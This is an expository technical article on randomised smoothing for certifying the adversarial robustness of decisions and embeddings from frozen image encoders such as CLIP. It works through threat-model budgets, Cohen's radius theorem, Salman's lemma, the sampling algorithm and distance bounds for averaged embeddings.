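# Randomised smoothing certificates for decisions built on a frozen encoder

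## What has to be certified: encoder, head, attack and guarantee

Randomised smoothing is a way of proving that small changes to a model's input cannot change its output. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on them all and combines the answers, for instance by majority vote. As the input changes, the combined answer shifts more gradually than a single answer would, and because the noise follows a known distribution, we can compute a limit on how fast it shifts. The method dates from about 2019 and was first used for classifiers, which are models that choose one label from a fixed list. It requires no access to the model's internals. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), which criticises how researchers present such proofs, accepts that smoothing works with almost any architecture, though it requires running the model a great many times.

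Many image systems now share one large network across tasks. The network, trained once, turns every image into a list of numbers, and small task models work from those numbers. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) describes one such network, from Meta, with 7 billion parameters. Its weights stay fixed, and a single pass through it can serve several tasks. *OmniStream* (2026) extends this design to robots, with one fixed network feeding light decoders, a language model and a module that predicts a robot's actions. A guarantee attached to the shared network would be very useful because every task built on the network could reuse it. Obtaining such a guarantee is possible, but making it strong enough to protect an actual decision is harder.

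### One encoder and three heads

An *encoder* turns an input into a vector, called the input's *embedding*, and the *head* is whatever turns that embedding into a decision. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, has two encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to place matching images and captions close together in a shared space (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Suppose one copy of CLIP's image encoder serves three heads.

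The simplest head is a linear classifier. It computes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates for each class and picks the class with the largest sum.

A caption search compares the image's embedding with the embeddings of a list of captions and returns the closest. Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

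Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the captions are "A photo of a cat", "A photo of a dog" and so on, finding the caption most similar to an image classifies the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled images.

The last head is a chatbot. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA-1.5 from a CLIP image encoder that takes 336 by 336 pixel images, a two-layer connector, and a language model called Vicuna that writes the answer. The head is the connector plus the language model, which has 7 or 13 billion parameters, so it is more than twenty times the size of the encoder. Unlike the classifier and the search, which use a single vector for the whole image, the chatbot takes one vector for each small patch, or 576 vectors if the patches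 are 14 pixels wide.

An encoder is *frozen* when nobody changes its weights for a new task. Freezing is common but not universal. *OpenVision* (2025) includes tests under two standard recipes for building chatbots. LLaVA-1.5 freezes the image encoder and trains only the connector and the language model, whereas Open-LLaVA-Next trains all three. The difference matters because a guarantee holds for one particular set of weights and no longer applies once someone updates them, even if the product is still called CLIP.

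### What the attacker may change

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change δ that someone adds to an input x to make the system's output wrong. If f is the encoder and g the head, the attacker looks for a δ with g(f(x + δ)) ≠ g(f(x)). A person can typically still recognise what the altered image shows. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this an evasion attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, and classify such attacks by what the attacker knows and wants. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the results. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong answer, and an untargeted attack at any wrong answer.

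These assumptions, together with a limit on the size of δ, make up the *threat model*. A proof of robustness covers every δ within the limit, no matter how the attacker found it, so most of the other assumptions become irrelevant. The limit itself, called the *budget*, still matters, and the literature measures it in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Let pixel values run from 0 to 1. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels then has n = 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 values. The Euclidean or ℓ2 length of a perturbation is

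‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

and its ℓ∞ size, usually called the per-pixel budget, is the largest change to any single value:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

Authors tend to write per-pixel budgets in 255ths because ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 16/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 16.

Smoothing with Gaussian noise, the usual kind, gives guarantees in Euclidean length. Attacks on CLIP and the chatbots built on it mostly come with per-pixel budgets. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, use 2/255 and 4/255. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, attack chatbots at 16/255 while stating their certificates in Euclidean length. To compare the two one needs the inequality

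‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

The right-hand side is reached when every value moves by the full amount. For the LLaVA image size, √n is about 582, so √n × 16/255 is about 36.5.

| Per-pixel budget | Largest Euclidean length, 224 × 224 colour image | Largest Euclidean length, 336 × 336 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| 16/255 | 24.3 | 36.5 |

To convert in the other direction, take a Euclidean budget of 0.5, which is within the range of 0.125 to 0.75 at which Xia and colleagues evaluate their embedding certificates. An attacker could use all of it to move one colour value by half its range, or to move 63 values (21 pixels) by 16/255 each. Spread evenly over the whole image, the same budget allows a change of 0.22/255 per value, less than a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. A full attack, which moves every value by 16/255, is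 therefore 73 times larger than a certificate at 0.5 covers. Xia and colleagues rightly treat their chatbot experiments as empirical tests, but a hurried reader who sees "certified" and "16/255" in the same paper could easily assume that the certificates cover attacks of that size.

Units cause similar but smaller mistakes. A length of 36.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 becomes roughly 9,300 on a scale from 0 to 255. Many encoders also rescale pixel values before the first layer, so a radius computed after that step is in different units from one computed before it. A radius for the 336 by 336 input also doesn't apply unchanged to the large photograph that software shrank to that size.

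Some attacks fit neither budget. Rotating a picture by a few degrees changes many pixels by a large amount, though a person hardly notices. Cullen and colleagues point out that proofs based on pixel distances are unlikely to cover such changes. The same is true of a sticker on a road sign, and of an attacker who leaves the image alone and rewrites the question to the chatbot.

### Measured and proved robustness

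Researchers usually test whether a system withstands attack by attacking it. Schlarmann and colleagues did this for CLIP. They adjusted the encoder's weights to keep the embedding of an attacked image close to the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. They then put the new encoder into existing chatbots, without retraining the chatbots, and ran strong attacks on the result. They aimed to protect every task that depends on CLIP, but their evidence is of *empirical robustness*, meaning robustness to the attacks they ran.

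Testing defences against known attacks has a poor track record. Vassilev and colleagues recount how Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and how Tramèr and colleagues later got around thirteen published defences by designing attacks for each one. Most of those defences had looked sound under the attacks their inventors tried.

*Certified robustness* means a proof that no perturbation within the budget succeeds. Attacks and certificates both bound r*, the distance from an input to the nearest input on which the decision differs. An attack that succeeds with a perturbation of length 3 shows that r* is at most 3, and a certified radius of 0.5 shows that it is at least 0.5. Where r* lies within that range is unknown, and a failed attack does not narrow the range because a better attack might succeed.

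Unlike some other proofs, a proof by smoothing has a small probability of giving a wrong radius, because it relies on an estimate of the smoothed model's behaviour from a finite number of noisy copies. The user fixes this probability in advance. The proof also applies only to the smoothed model, so someone who computes a certificate and then deploys the plain encoder to save time has no guarantee.

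A certified decision can be stable and still wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every image, which is certified everywhere but useless. If an image was tampered with before it arrived, the certificate may well apply to the wrong answer. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the system decides correctly and with a certified radius of at least a given size. Calculating it requires labelled test data, so it describes a test set, and an operator cannot use it to check whether a new image is clean.

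### Holding the decision still, or the embedding

Most users care that the decision stays the same. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives the standard definition: a model is robust at x if its output is identical for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε. For an encoder f and a head g, this means g(f(x′)) = g(f(x)) for every such x′, and a proof of it is a *decision certificate*. A new head needs a new certificate because the condition depends on g.

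A *feature certificate* is instead a proof that, for every x′ within the budget, the embedding f(x′) stays within a stated distance or angle of a reference embedding for x. The proof does not involve the head.

The natural measure of how far an embedding can move is the *Lipschitz constant*, the smallest number L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖₂ for all inputs x and y

If an encoder has Lipschitz constant 2, moving the input by 0.5 moves the embedding by at most 1. A known constant is therefore a feature certificate that holds at every input. For a deep network, the constant is hard to determine. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an easy upper bound, but it can be very loose. The CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 has 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). If each layer could double a distance, the product would be about 17 million, a valid bound but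 too loose to be useful. Smoothing avoids this problem because averaging over noise yields an encoder whose constant can be stated without examining the layers. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) uses smoothing for this purpose.

*REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) describes a setting where it makes sense to certify the embedding rather than the decision. A provider trains an encoder and sells access to it over the internet. Clients send images, receive embeddings and train their own classifiers. The provider does not know the classifiers, and the clients cannot inspect the encoder, which rules out proof methods that work through a network layer by layer. A client could still smooth the whole pipeline, but would have to send each test image some 10,000 times with fresh noise, and would need further queries for noisy training images in every round of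 training. A feature certificate, which bounds how far the embedding can move, depends only on the encoder and the image. The provider can compute it once, and each client then compares it with their own *margin*, the distance from the embedding to the nearest point where that client's decision changes. If the embedding can move by at most 0.3, this proves that the decision cannot change for a client with a margin of 0.4, but not for one with a margin of 0.2.

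The argument about compute is weaker when one organisation runs both the encoder and the head. It can store the 10,000 noisy embeddings of an image, run each small head on them and take a majority vote over that head's outputs. This takes little compute for a linear classifier but is infeasible for a chatbot. The argument about unknown heads still holds, because a provider cannot run the vote for heads that do not exist yet.

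Because a feature certificate is general rather than specific to one head, it can fail to show that a decision is safe when the embedding moves a long way in a direction the head ignores. The form of the certificate also limits who can use it. Schlarmann and colleagues observe that multiplying an embedding by a positive factor does not change cosine similarity, but chatbots use the embedding with its length intact. A limit on the angle therefore helps caption search but does not cover the chatbot. A certificate for the single whole-image vector, which Xia and colleagues certify by default, also leaves the chatbot uncovered when it works from the patches.

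### The choices, in order

1. Fix the threat model: the type of budget, its size, the image resolution and the pixel scale. Anyone who needs protection against 16/255 on every value of a LLaVA-sized image needs a Euclidean radius of 36.5, and it is better to learn that before buying computing time than after.
2. Establish which weights are in use, whether they will stay frozen, and which of the encoder's outputs each head takes.
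3. List the heads. For a single known classifier, a decision certificate for the whole pipeline is the direct route. Unknown or numerous heads are the reason to consider a feature certificate.
4. For a feature certificate, choose how to combine the noisy embeddings. One can take their mean, or the centre of a small ball that holds at least half of them. Choose also between a limit on distance and a limit on angle, according to what the heads use.
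5. Decide how to obtain the margin. Geometry supplies it for a linear classifier or a caption search, and a deeper classifier needs a certificate of its own. A chatbot that writes free text has no obvious margin. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, bring in a further classifier, an "oracle" that judges the generated answers, and their guarantee depends on a limit to that classifier's error rate.
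6. Set the noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, and the number of noisy copies. More noise can support a larger radius, but a frozen encoder may never have met noisy images in training, so this choice often brings another with it: whether to put a denoiser in front of the encoder.

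## Certifying the whole pipeline by majority vote

The most direct decision certificate ignores the join between encoder and head. If f is the frozen encoder and g the head, then h(x) = g(f(x)) takes an image and returns a class, and smoothing applies to h as it would to any classifier. Call h the base classifier. The smoothed classifier H returns the class that h is most likely to return on a noisy copy:

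H(x) = the class c with the largest P(h(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that every input coordinate gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Four papers dated between February 2018 and June 2019 show how far an attacker can move x before H(x) changes.

### From privacy to a tight radius

The first guarantee came from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics about a database without exposing any single record. A differentially private computation adds enough noise that a small change to the database barely alters the probability of any output. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Let s_A be the leading class's average score over the noise and s_B the runner-up's. Two constants β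 and γ depend on the noise level and the size of the attack. The decision cannot change if

s_A > e^(2β) · s_B + (1 + e^β) · γ

No later computation can undo a differential privacy guarantee, so any network can follow once the noise has been added. Lecuyer and colleagues used this to put a small noisy autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) in front of an existing classifier, Inception-v3. After brief fine-tuning, this produced the first certified model for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. However, the radii were small. The privacy inequality for Gaussian noise requires β ≤ 1, which limits the radius to 0.57σ even if every noisy copy gets the same answer.

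Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) removed that ceiling in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* by using Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For two Gaussians with the same σ and centres a distance r apart, the divergence of order a is a·r²/(2σ²), and passing samples through a network cannot increase it. Li and colleagues calculated how large the divergence must be before the most probable class can change, and solved for r.

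Both formulas still understate how robust the smoothed classifier is. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the exact radius by finding the worst possible base classifier. The table compares the three radii when all of h's remaining votes go to a single runner-up.

| Method of proof | Votes split 80% to 20% | Votes split 99% to 1% |
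|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy (2018) | 0.24σ | 0.55σ |
| Rényi divergence (2018) | 0.67σ | 1.91σ |
| Worst-case classifier (2019) | 0.84σ | 2.33σ |

A few months later, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) derived the same radius from a more general fact that covers any averaged score, not only votes (*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*).

### Cohen's theorem and the worst-case half-space

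Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Suppose that on noisy copies of x the base classifier returns class A with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B, where p_B ≤ p_A. Then H(x + δ) = A for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

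If we know only p_A, we can set p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

To prove this, we fix an attack δ of length r. We know only that the region where h returns A has probability at least p_A under a Gaussian centred on x. The attack moves the centre to x + δ, and we want the smallest probability the region can have after the move. At a point z, the new density divided by the old one is exp(δ·z/σ² + constant), so the ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of the attack, and it increases in that direction.

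The worst region for A therefore consists of the points that lose most. We build it by starting far behind x and adding points until the region holds exactly p_A. The result is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ:

{z : δ·(z − x) ≤ σ · r · Φ⁻¹(p_A)}

Any other region with the same starting probability includes some points beyond this boundary in place of points behind it, and swapping them back would lower its probability after the move. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of the old centre and σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − r ahead of the new one, so after the attack A's probability is at least

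Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

By a symmetric argument, a rival class's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Class A remains the most probable class as long as its lower bound exceeds the rival's upper bound, and solving for r gives r < R.

For example, if σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. An attack of length 0.2 can reduce A's share of the votes from 90% to 68% at worst, and an attack of length 0.32 can reduce it to about half.

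The theorem is tight because the half-space classifier is a possible h, so no proof that uses only p_A and p_B can give a larger radius. A particular h may still be far more robust than its certificate shows. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that gives the same answer everywhere but has a certified radius arbitrarily close to zero. By contrast, for a two-class classifier that is linear in the pixels, smoothing changes no decision and R is the exact distance to the boundary.

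### Salman's lemma

Let s be any function that assigns each image a number from 0 to 1, and let ŝ(x) be its average over noisy copies of x. Salman and colleagues proved that

|Φ⁻¹(ŝ(x)) − Φ⁻¹(ŝ(y))| ≤ ‖x − y‖₂ / σ

In other words, Φ⁻¹(ŝ) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however jagged s itself may be.

The proof uses the half-space again. The slope of ŝ at x in a direction u of length 1 is the mean of s(x + ε)·(u·ε), divided by σ². Among all functions s with average p, this slope is largest when s equals 1 where u·ε is large and 0 elsewhere. The largest slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule the slope of Φ⁻¹(ŝ) is at most 1/σ.

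To derive Cohen's theorem, let one score be 1 when h returns A and 0 otherwise, and define a second score the same way for B. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, an attack of length r lowers A's average score by at most r/σ and raises B's by at most the same amount, so their order cannot change until 2r/σ reaches the original gap.

Salman and colleagues also give a simpler bound: ŝ itself changes by at most √(2/π)/σ per unit of input distance. This bound is much weaker for confident classifiers because it never certifies a radius above 0.63σ. An average close to 0 or 1 can change only slowly, which the bound on the Φ⁻¹ scale accounts for.

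The lemma matters for encoders because s can be a score other than a vote, such as the cosine similarity between a noisy embedding and a fixed vector, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the average score at x is p, then the average score at any point within distance r of x is between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states these bounds for class probabilities. With σ = 0.25, an average score of 0.9 stays between 0.81 and 0.95 for every attack of length up to 0.1.

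### The certification algorithm

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Draw a few noisy copies of x, typically 100. Run h on them and note the most common class, A.
2. Draw n fresh noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count the number k that h assigns to A.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound p. This is the value of the true probability at which a count of k or more would occur with probability exactly α, the chosen failure probability.
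4. If p is above 1/2, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

A radius that the algorithm returns is valid with probability at least 1 − α. The fresh copies in step 2 are essential because a class that came out on top partly by luck would have an inflated count if the same copies were used to select and measure it. Seferis and colleagues print a shortened version that uses one set of copies for both, so anyone who implements it needs an additional argument before quoting α.

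Step 4 treats all votes not cast for A as votes for a single rival. Cohen and colleagues found that this was usually close to the truth on their data. It can weaken the certificate for a caption search with many similar captions, because votes scatter among them. If A receives 45% and no other caption more than 5%, the full theorem gives a radius of 0.76σ, but the algorithm abstains. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the top two shares separately and splitting α between the estimates.

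Now take σ = 0.25, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. If h returns A on 99,000 copies, the lower bound is p = 0.98899 and the radius is 2.29 × 0.25 = 0.57. If all 100,000 copies agree, the true probability may still be slightly below 1. The bound is then

p = α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

and the radius is 3.81σ, or 0.95. No image can get more than this, even if h returns A on every possible input.

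| Noisy copies (α = 0.001) | Radius if all copies agree | Radius if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.76σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.11σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.23σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.26σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.28σ |

Seferis and colleagues argue that one can use a hundred to a thousand times fewer copies with little loss. In the table, the loss seems to depend on the image. Going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 shrinks the radius by 12% when 90% of the copies agree, but by 35% when all of them do.

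The cap is also a quick way to check a published table. The summary table in Cohen and colleagues pairs a radius of 2.0 with a noise level of 0.50, which is impossible at 100,000 copies because the cap is 1.91. Their detailed results list the figure under a noise level of 1.00.

For attacks with a per-pixel budget, the cap determines how much noise a certificate needs. A budget of 2/255 on a 224 by 224 image allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 3.0, so σ must be at least 0.79. Covering 16/255 on a LLaVA-sized image means certifying a length of 36.5, which would take σ = 9.6 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That much noise would make any image unrecognisable, and extra copies raise the cap far too slowly to help.

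The largest radius that can be certified is smaller when averaging scores instead of votes. Clopper–Pearson applies only to counts, so Lecuyer and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any numbers between 0 and 1. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all score exactly 1, the inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.994 on the mean, which limits the radius to 2.52σ.

### Answering a live query

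Certifying an image takes far more copies than classifying it. For live use, Cohen and colleagues classify fewer copies and compare the two highest class counts. The procedure returns the most common class if a statistical test rules out a tie, and otherwise abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, classifying an image with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, and the procedure answered correctly on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

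An attacker can cause abstentions even within the certified radius. The certificate covers H, which Cohen and colleagues define by exact probabilities, whereas the live procedure estimates those probabilities from a finite sample. An attack just inside the radius can push A's share down to slightly over half, and the procedure will then often abstain. This prevents a right answer without producing a wrong one, which is less of a problem for a system that passes its abstentions to a person than for one that must act at once.

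### What a whole-pipeline certificate buys and costs

The theorem holds for any head h, whether a linear classifier, a caption search or a deep network, and requires no margin for it. The head can use one vector for the whole image or one for each patch. Embedding movement that doesn't affect the head's output can make a feature certificate fail, but it changes no votes and so doesn't reduce the radius of this certificate.

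However, the certificate applies to only one h. Adding a single caption to the list in a caption search creates a new classifier, so the old certificates no longer apply. Certification also takes a lot of compute. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with ResNet-50, a small network by present standards. At that speed, 1,000 images take about 30 hours, and certifying ten tasks separately takes about 300 hours.

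Most of that repetition is avoidable because the noise is added before the encoder, so the same stored embeddings can be used for every small head's vote. Storage is manageable for whole-image vectors, since 100,000 embeddings of 1,000 four-byte numbers take up 400 megabytes per image. A head that takes 576 patch vectors of that length as input requires 230 gigabytes per image. An operator who already has all the heads can keep only the vote counts and doesn't need to store the embeddings.

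When heads share copies, each head's certificate still fails with probability at most α, but the chance that at least one fails is higher. For the certificates of all T heads to hold together with probability at least 1 − α, it is enough to run each at failure probability α/T, because the chance that any of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances. This Bonferroni correction remains valid even though the heads share the same noise. Lecuyer and colleagues apply the same reasoning across the labels of one classifier.

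The correction lowers the cap on the certified radius only slightly. With 100,000 copies and an overall α of 0.001, certifying 100 heads lowers the cap from 3.81σ to 3.68σ. Covering 500 images as well, for 50,000 certificates in all, lowers it to 3.57σ. If the number of heads is unknown, the operator can give half of α to the first head, a quarter to the second and so on. The twentieth head then has a cap of 3.53σ.

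Each head has to be fixed before anyone looks at the estimation copies. A developer can easily break this condition by tuning a head on an image's stored embeddings, or by trying many heads and keeping the one with the largest radius. In both cases, the developer uses the same sample to choose the head and to measure its radius. Drawing fresh copies solves the problem. If the developer only picked a head from a list, counting every candidate in T is also enough.

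### Certified accuracy on ImageNet since 2019

Lecuyer and colleagues certified 60% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.1. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at a radius of 0.5, using a ResNet-50 that they trained on noisy images. Salman and colleagues raised this to 56%, and raised the share certified at a radius of 2.0 from 19% to 28%. They kept the same certificate and improved the classifier by training it on attacks against its smoothed version.

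Cohen et al. computed their figures on 500 images, each with a 0.1% chance of a wrong radius. Their correction for this lowers the 49% figure to about 48%.

Most of the more recent methods put a denoiser in front of the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, compare three versions of this design, all with an 87-million-parameter classifier. The table lists their certified accuracies alongside Cohen's.

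| System | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Denoiser, classifier left as it was | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on the hardest denoised images (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Only the second row applies to a frozen encoder, since the others all involve training the network to cope with noise or with the denoiser's mistakes. The unmodified classifier in that row does much better than the 2019 result at a radius of 0.5, but hardly better at 3.0.

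The 2025 figures are imprecise because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images. The 74% has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way, and its lead over 68% amounts to six images. With 10,000 copies per image, certifying a radius of 3.0 at σ = 1.0 allows at most three dissenting votes, so the vote was nearly unanimous for each of the 29% of images in the last column.

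Other recent gains also require changing the network or the smoothing. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train a model that handles the noise in a single pass. It beats earlier diffusion-based methods on ImageNet by 5.3% on average, with about one eighty-fifth of the inference compute, but it requires fine-tuning. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, return to differential privacy to certify a denoiser that adapts to each image, and report that both certified and ordinary accuracy can rise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* varies the noise level between inputs, which requires additional proof because Cohen's theorem assumes the same σ at x and at x + δ.

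*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the highest numbers of 2026, certifying 81% of images at radius 3.0 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, against 29% for the best earlier method in its comparison. These numbers need careful reading. The radii are ℓ1 radii, which limit the sum of the absolute changes to all values, so a radius of 3.0 covers far fewer attacks than a Euclidean radius of 3.0. The method also replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. Cohen's guarantee concerns the votes of the real network, so a user should check that the proof bounds the approximation error before relying on such a radius.

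## Certifying an averaged embedding

A majority-vote certificate applies to only one head. To certify the embedding without fixing the head, we need to combine thousands of noisy vectors into a single vector that changes slowly as the image changes.

### Why averaging works where voting does not

A majority vote counts repeated answers. A classifier with 1,000 classes repeats itself constantly, but an encoder almost never returns exactly the same vector for two noisy copies. After 100,000 copies there would be 100,000 candidates with one vote each. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, ran into this problem with image search, where a system compares the embedding of a query image with the embeddings of a gallery and returns the nearest. They replaced the vote with a mean. For an encoder f, the *averaged embedding* is

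f̂(x) = E[f(x + ε)], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

and E stands for the mean over the noise.

Moving x changes the weights in this mean but not the vectors being averaged, because the encoder returns the same f(z) at any point z of image space, wherever the noise is centred. An attack therefore only changes how likely each point is to be sampled, and we can calculate that change from the Gaussian density, however erratic the encoder is.

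Averaging is also linear. For any fixed vector v,

v · f̂(x) = E[v · f(x + ε)]

The right-hand side is a mean of ordinary numbers, so results about averaged scores, such as Salman's lemma, apply to vectors one direction at a time. Both guarantees below depend on this.

Certifying a mean embedding requires the embeddings to have bounded length. Suppose an encoder returns a vector of length 1,000 in one small region of image space and zero everywhere else. If an attack raises the chance of landing in that region from 0.1% to 0.2%, the mean moves by 1, and a longer vector would move it further. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, had this problem with object detectors, which output the coordinates of boxes, and used the median of each coordinate instead. A few extreme outputs hardly affect a median. After an attack of length 0.5σ, the new median must lie between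 the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original outputs. But the mean is easier to work with for embeddings, because a median taken coordinate by coordinate depends on the choice of axes, and its inner product with a caption's embedding is not the median of the noisy inner products.

Let F be the largest possible length of an embedding. Heads that use cosine similarity divide each embedding by its length, so F = 1 as long as the division happens before the averaging. For other heads, one can choose F, shorten every longer vector to length F, and treat that step as part of the encoder. If the encoder ends in layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard spread and then applies learned weights, those weights give a bound. The proof has to cover every input, including very noisy images, so the length of the longest embedding in a test set is not a valid F. If a head takes 576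 patch vectors, one can stack them into a single vector, which has F = 24 if each patch vector has length 1.

### The distance bound

Let the attack δ have length r. Wu and colleagues proved that

‖f̂(x + δ) − f̂(x)‖₂ ≤ 2F · (2Φ(r/2σ) − 1)

The shortest proof looks at the movement along a single direction.

1. Let D be the difference f̂(x + δ) − f̂(x), and let u be the vector of length 1 that points the same way. (If D is zero there is nothing to prove.) The length of D is u · D. By linearity, this is the change in the mean of a single number, u · f(z), which always lies between −F and F.
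2. Rescale that number to run from 0 to 1 by setting s(z) = (u · f(z) + F)/(2F). If ŝ is the average of s over the noise, the length of D is 2F · (ŝ(x + δ) − ŝ(x)).
3. Ask how much any such average can rise. It rises most if s equals 1 at every point that the attack has made more likely and 0 at every other point. The points that became more likely are those closer to x + δ than to x, and a flat boundary halfway between the two centres separates them from the rest. The boundary is r/2 from each centre, so the region beyond it has probability Φ(r/2σ) after the attack and 1 − Φ(r/2σ) before. The rise is at most 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1, and multiplying by 2F gives the bound.

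The direction u depends on x and δ, but this does no harm because the third step holds for every function s.

Neither the number of pixels nor the size of the embedding appears in the result. Less careful proofs can introduce one or the other. Bounding each coordinate of a 768-number embedding separately and then combining the bounds could make the result √768, or about 28, times larger. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) describes another loose bound, for classifiers that learn a new class from a handful of examples by comparing embeddings. The obvious way to extend Salman's argument to vectors is to differentiate the averaged embedding and bound the length of everything inside the integral. That leaves the mean length of the whole noise vector, about σ√n for an image with n values. For a 336 by 336 colour image, the constant would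 be about 730 times too large.

Pautov and colleagues avoid this by rotating the coordinates so that the first axis points along the direction of movement. Only the noise along that axis then matters, and its mean absolute value is σ√(2/π) whatever the number of pixels. They conclude that the averaged embedding of an encoder with unit-length outputs has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ. For a general F this becomes

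L = F√(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.80 F/σ

L is also the slope of Wu's bound at r = 0. The bound flattens as r grows, so it lies below the line L · r for all r > 0.

| Length of attack | Largest movement by Wu's curve (F = 1) | Largest movement by the straight line (F = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5σ | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| σ | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 2σ | 1.37 | 1.60 |
| 3σ | 1.73 | 2.39 |

Two vectors of length at most 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the straight-line bound is useless for attacks longer than 2.5σ. Wu and colleagues therefore use the curved bound. For attacks shorter than σ, the two bounds differ by less than 5%, and the straight-line bound is good enough.

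Solving Wu's bound for r gives the attack length up to which the averaged embedding provably stays within a distance m:

r = 2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + m/(4F))

With F = 1 and m = 0.3, the certified radius is 0.38σ. Guaranteeing that an attack of length 0.5 moves the averaged embedding by no more than 0.3 requires σ of about 1.3. Few frozen encoders produce useful embeddings at that noise level.

### Why the distance bound cannot be improved in general

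Wu and colleagues show that their bound is tight with an encoder that takes one number and returns one number: F if the input is positive and −F if it is negative. Its averaged embedding is

f̂(x) = F · (2Φ(x/σ) − 1)

For positive x, the inputs x and −x are 2x apart, and their averaged embeddings differ by 2F(2Φ(x/σ) − 1), which is exactly the bound at r = 2x. The example extends to images if the encoder returns a fixed vector v of length F on one side of a plane through image space and −v on the other. Therefore, no formula that uses only F, σ and r can give a smaller bound.

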